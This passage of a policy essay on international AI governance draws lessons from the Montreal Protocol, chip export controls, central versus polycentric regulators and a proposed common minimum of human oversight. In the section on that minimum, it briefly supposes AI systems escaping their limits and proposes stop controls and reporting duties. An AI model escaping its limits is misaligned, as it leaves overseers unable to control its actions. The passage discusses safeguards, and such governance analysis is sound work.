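Customs officers inspected cargo at members' borders, so a non-member could not sell to members unchecked even if it kept inspectors out of its factories. The members also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, because the finished product would have carried little or no trace of how the factory had cleaned it.

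By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty originally set out to eliminate. The trade measures were only one reason. Companies found substitutes for CFCs, the United States expected to benefit from the cuts even if it acted alone, and richer members paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' extra costs.

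The treaty also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement, and emissions fell. China could not have refused this monitoring, because the instruments measured air outside its borders. Even so, the breach lasted about six years before anyone reported it.

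Advanced chips are AI's closest counterpart to CFCs. They are physical goods, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. A group of countries that included the main suppliers could refuse to sell chips to developers that rejected a common minimum. But developers may come to need fewer chips for the same result. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that in computer vision, better algorithms halve the computing power required about every six months. At that rate, after three years a developer could do the same work with a sixty-fourth of the computing power.

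Controls on chips also do not show how people oversee the systems that run on them. Examining code written by AI cannot show whether a person reviewed it, just as examining a circuit board cannot show whether it was cleaned with CFCs. There is also no equivalent of the air samples, since no instrument can measure from outside how much a country delegates to AI. Trade measures could not replace inspectors, though they could give countries a strong reason to accept them.

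### What a central authority would change

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that separate national and professional bodies can control advanced AI under strong competitive pressure. Professional norms can work when researchers agree on the aim and little money or power is at stake. At Asilomar in 1975, for example, biologists agreed on safety measures for recombinant DNA research. But disapproval from colleagues is a weak deterrent for someone who expects to gain a fortune or a military advantage by being first.

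National laws carry heavier penalties, but they may exempt security agencies and do little to restrain rivals abroad. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a country that restricts only itself to one that disarms alone in the hope of world peace, and conclude that some form of international governance is necessary.

Al Jazeera reported that on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Guterres's term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to pursue it.

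A year would be very fast. Hadfield and Clark note that an international effort to harmonise rules for medical devices began in 1992 and had failed after twenty years. Once a central body exists, it can act much faster if its members have given it the power. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. A framework for AI would need a similar procedure to keep up with the technology, but governments are likely to find it hard to accept.

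Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests it should control, is a risk under both central and polycentric governance. A central body gives companies and governments a single target. Bova and colleagues suggest that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most regulators when there are many of them. But if the company could choose its regulator, it would need to collude with only one.

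A central body is also brittle because there may be no backup if it fails. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that international bodies often reflect the balance of power when they were created and lose authority as that balance shifts. Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body could be beneficial but warned that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation.

There is usually a trade-off between how many countries an agreement includes and how much it asks of them. The major powers joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but it had no verification system, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They attribute the American and Russian reductions in nuclear warheads to each side already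 having so many that one more added little. Agreement on AI will be harder if more capable systems keep bringing a further advantage.

A smaller group could agree on stricter rules, but a central body would still face competition if some powers stayed out. Lenders outside the body would face no penalty for dropping human review, and member governments would come under pressure to relax the rule. Members could exclude outsiders from their markets, as members of the Montreal Protocol did. This would put strong pressure on a small country, but excluding the United States or China would also cost the members a great deal, and firms in either country could sell to their large domestic market instead.

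Retaliation might also come too late. A conditional commitment depends on the threat of retaliation in later rounds. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a single breach involving transformative AI could give the violator enough power to prevent any retaliation. They therefore want any verification system to detect a breach before it can change the balance of power, and to leave no country worse off if the agreement collapses.

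### A common minimum with freedom above it

The record of port inspections and trade measures suggests a division of work in which countries agree on a short list of duties that inspectors can check, and each country or state can add stricter rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the term regulatory interoperability for deliberate overlap between governments' rules, intended partly to stop international companies from shopping for the most convenient regulator. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a federal form of polycentric governance for AI, though it is designed for liberal democracies with market economies.

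A common minimum of human oversight might require a working stop control, prompt reports when an AI system escapes its limits, and unannounced drills to test whether reviewers catch serious errors. A person would have to approve a decision in advance only if nobody could reverse it in time. Each government could then decide for itself whether to require, for example, human review of every refused loan, and other countries could learn from the results.

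The list of common duties needs to be short because each extra duty gives governments another reason to stay out. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that even Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's abandoned AI law, called it "pretty aggressive." But a list that is too short may leave out the duties that protect people most. Drills in using a stop control are probably the hardest duty to secure and the one most worth insisting on, since a company can have a perfect stop control that nobody ever uses.

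Each government would enforce the minimum on any company that sold in its market, wherever it was based. The combined penalties from courts, insurers and regulators would have to exceed what companies could gain by cheating, even if one of the three lapsed. Governments would also need their own staff to test private auditors, and poorer countries would need help paying for inspectors, as they did for replacing CFCs. Member countries would have to be able to tighten the duties by a vote, because the agreement would soon be out of date if every change needed unanimous consent.

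Many companies and governments oppose even a modest minimum. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite industry warnings that compliance costs will drive AI development to places with fewer rules, and government moves to deregulate to stay competitive. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Developers that fear leaks to rivals would also resist inspections. A company that is ahead has less reason to accept limits than one that is unsure of its position.

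Others, including supporters of federal pre-emption in the United States, accept a common rule but oppose letting jurisdictions set stricter ones. A minimum that overrode only conflicting local rules would address most of their concern.

Countries without a large AI industry may object for a different reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect them to hesitate before trusting richer countries with control of the technology, and warn that small groups of leading countries could shut them out of important decisions. Their support would probably depend on having a vote on the rules, access to the benefits of AI, and money for inspectors.

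The design also leaves a gap in military AI that its supporters can't close by themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues see great promise in tying market access to safety standards for civilian AI, but they don't think it can stop a military race. An army doesn't need access to a foreign market to use AI at home. A common minimum for armed forces would require the rival powers to agree on which decisions people must make and to let each other check compliance. So far, the United States and China have announced only a general understanding that people should stay involved.
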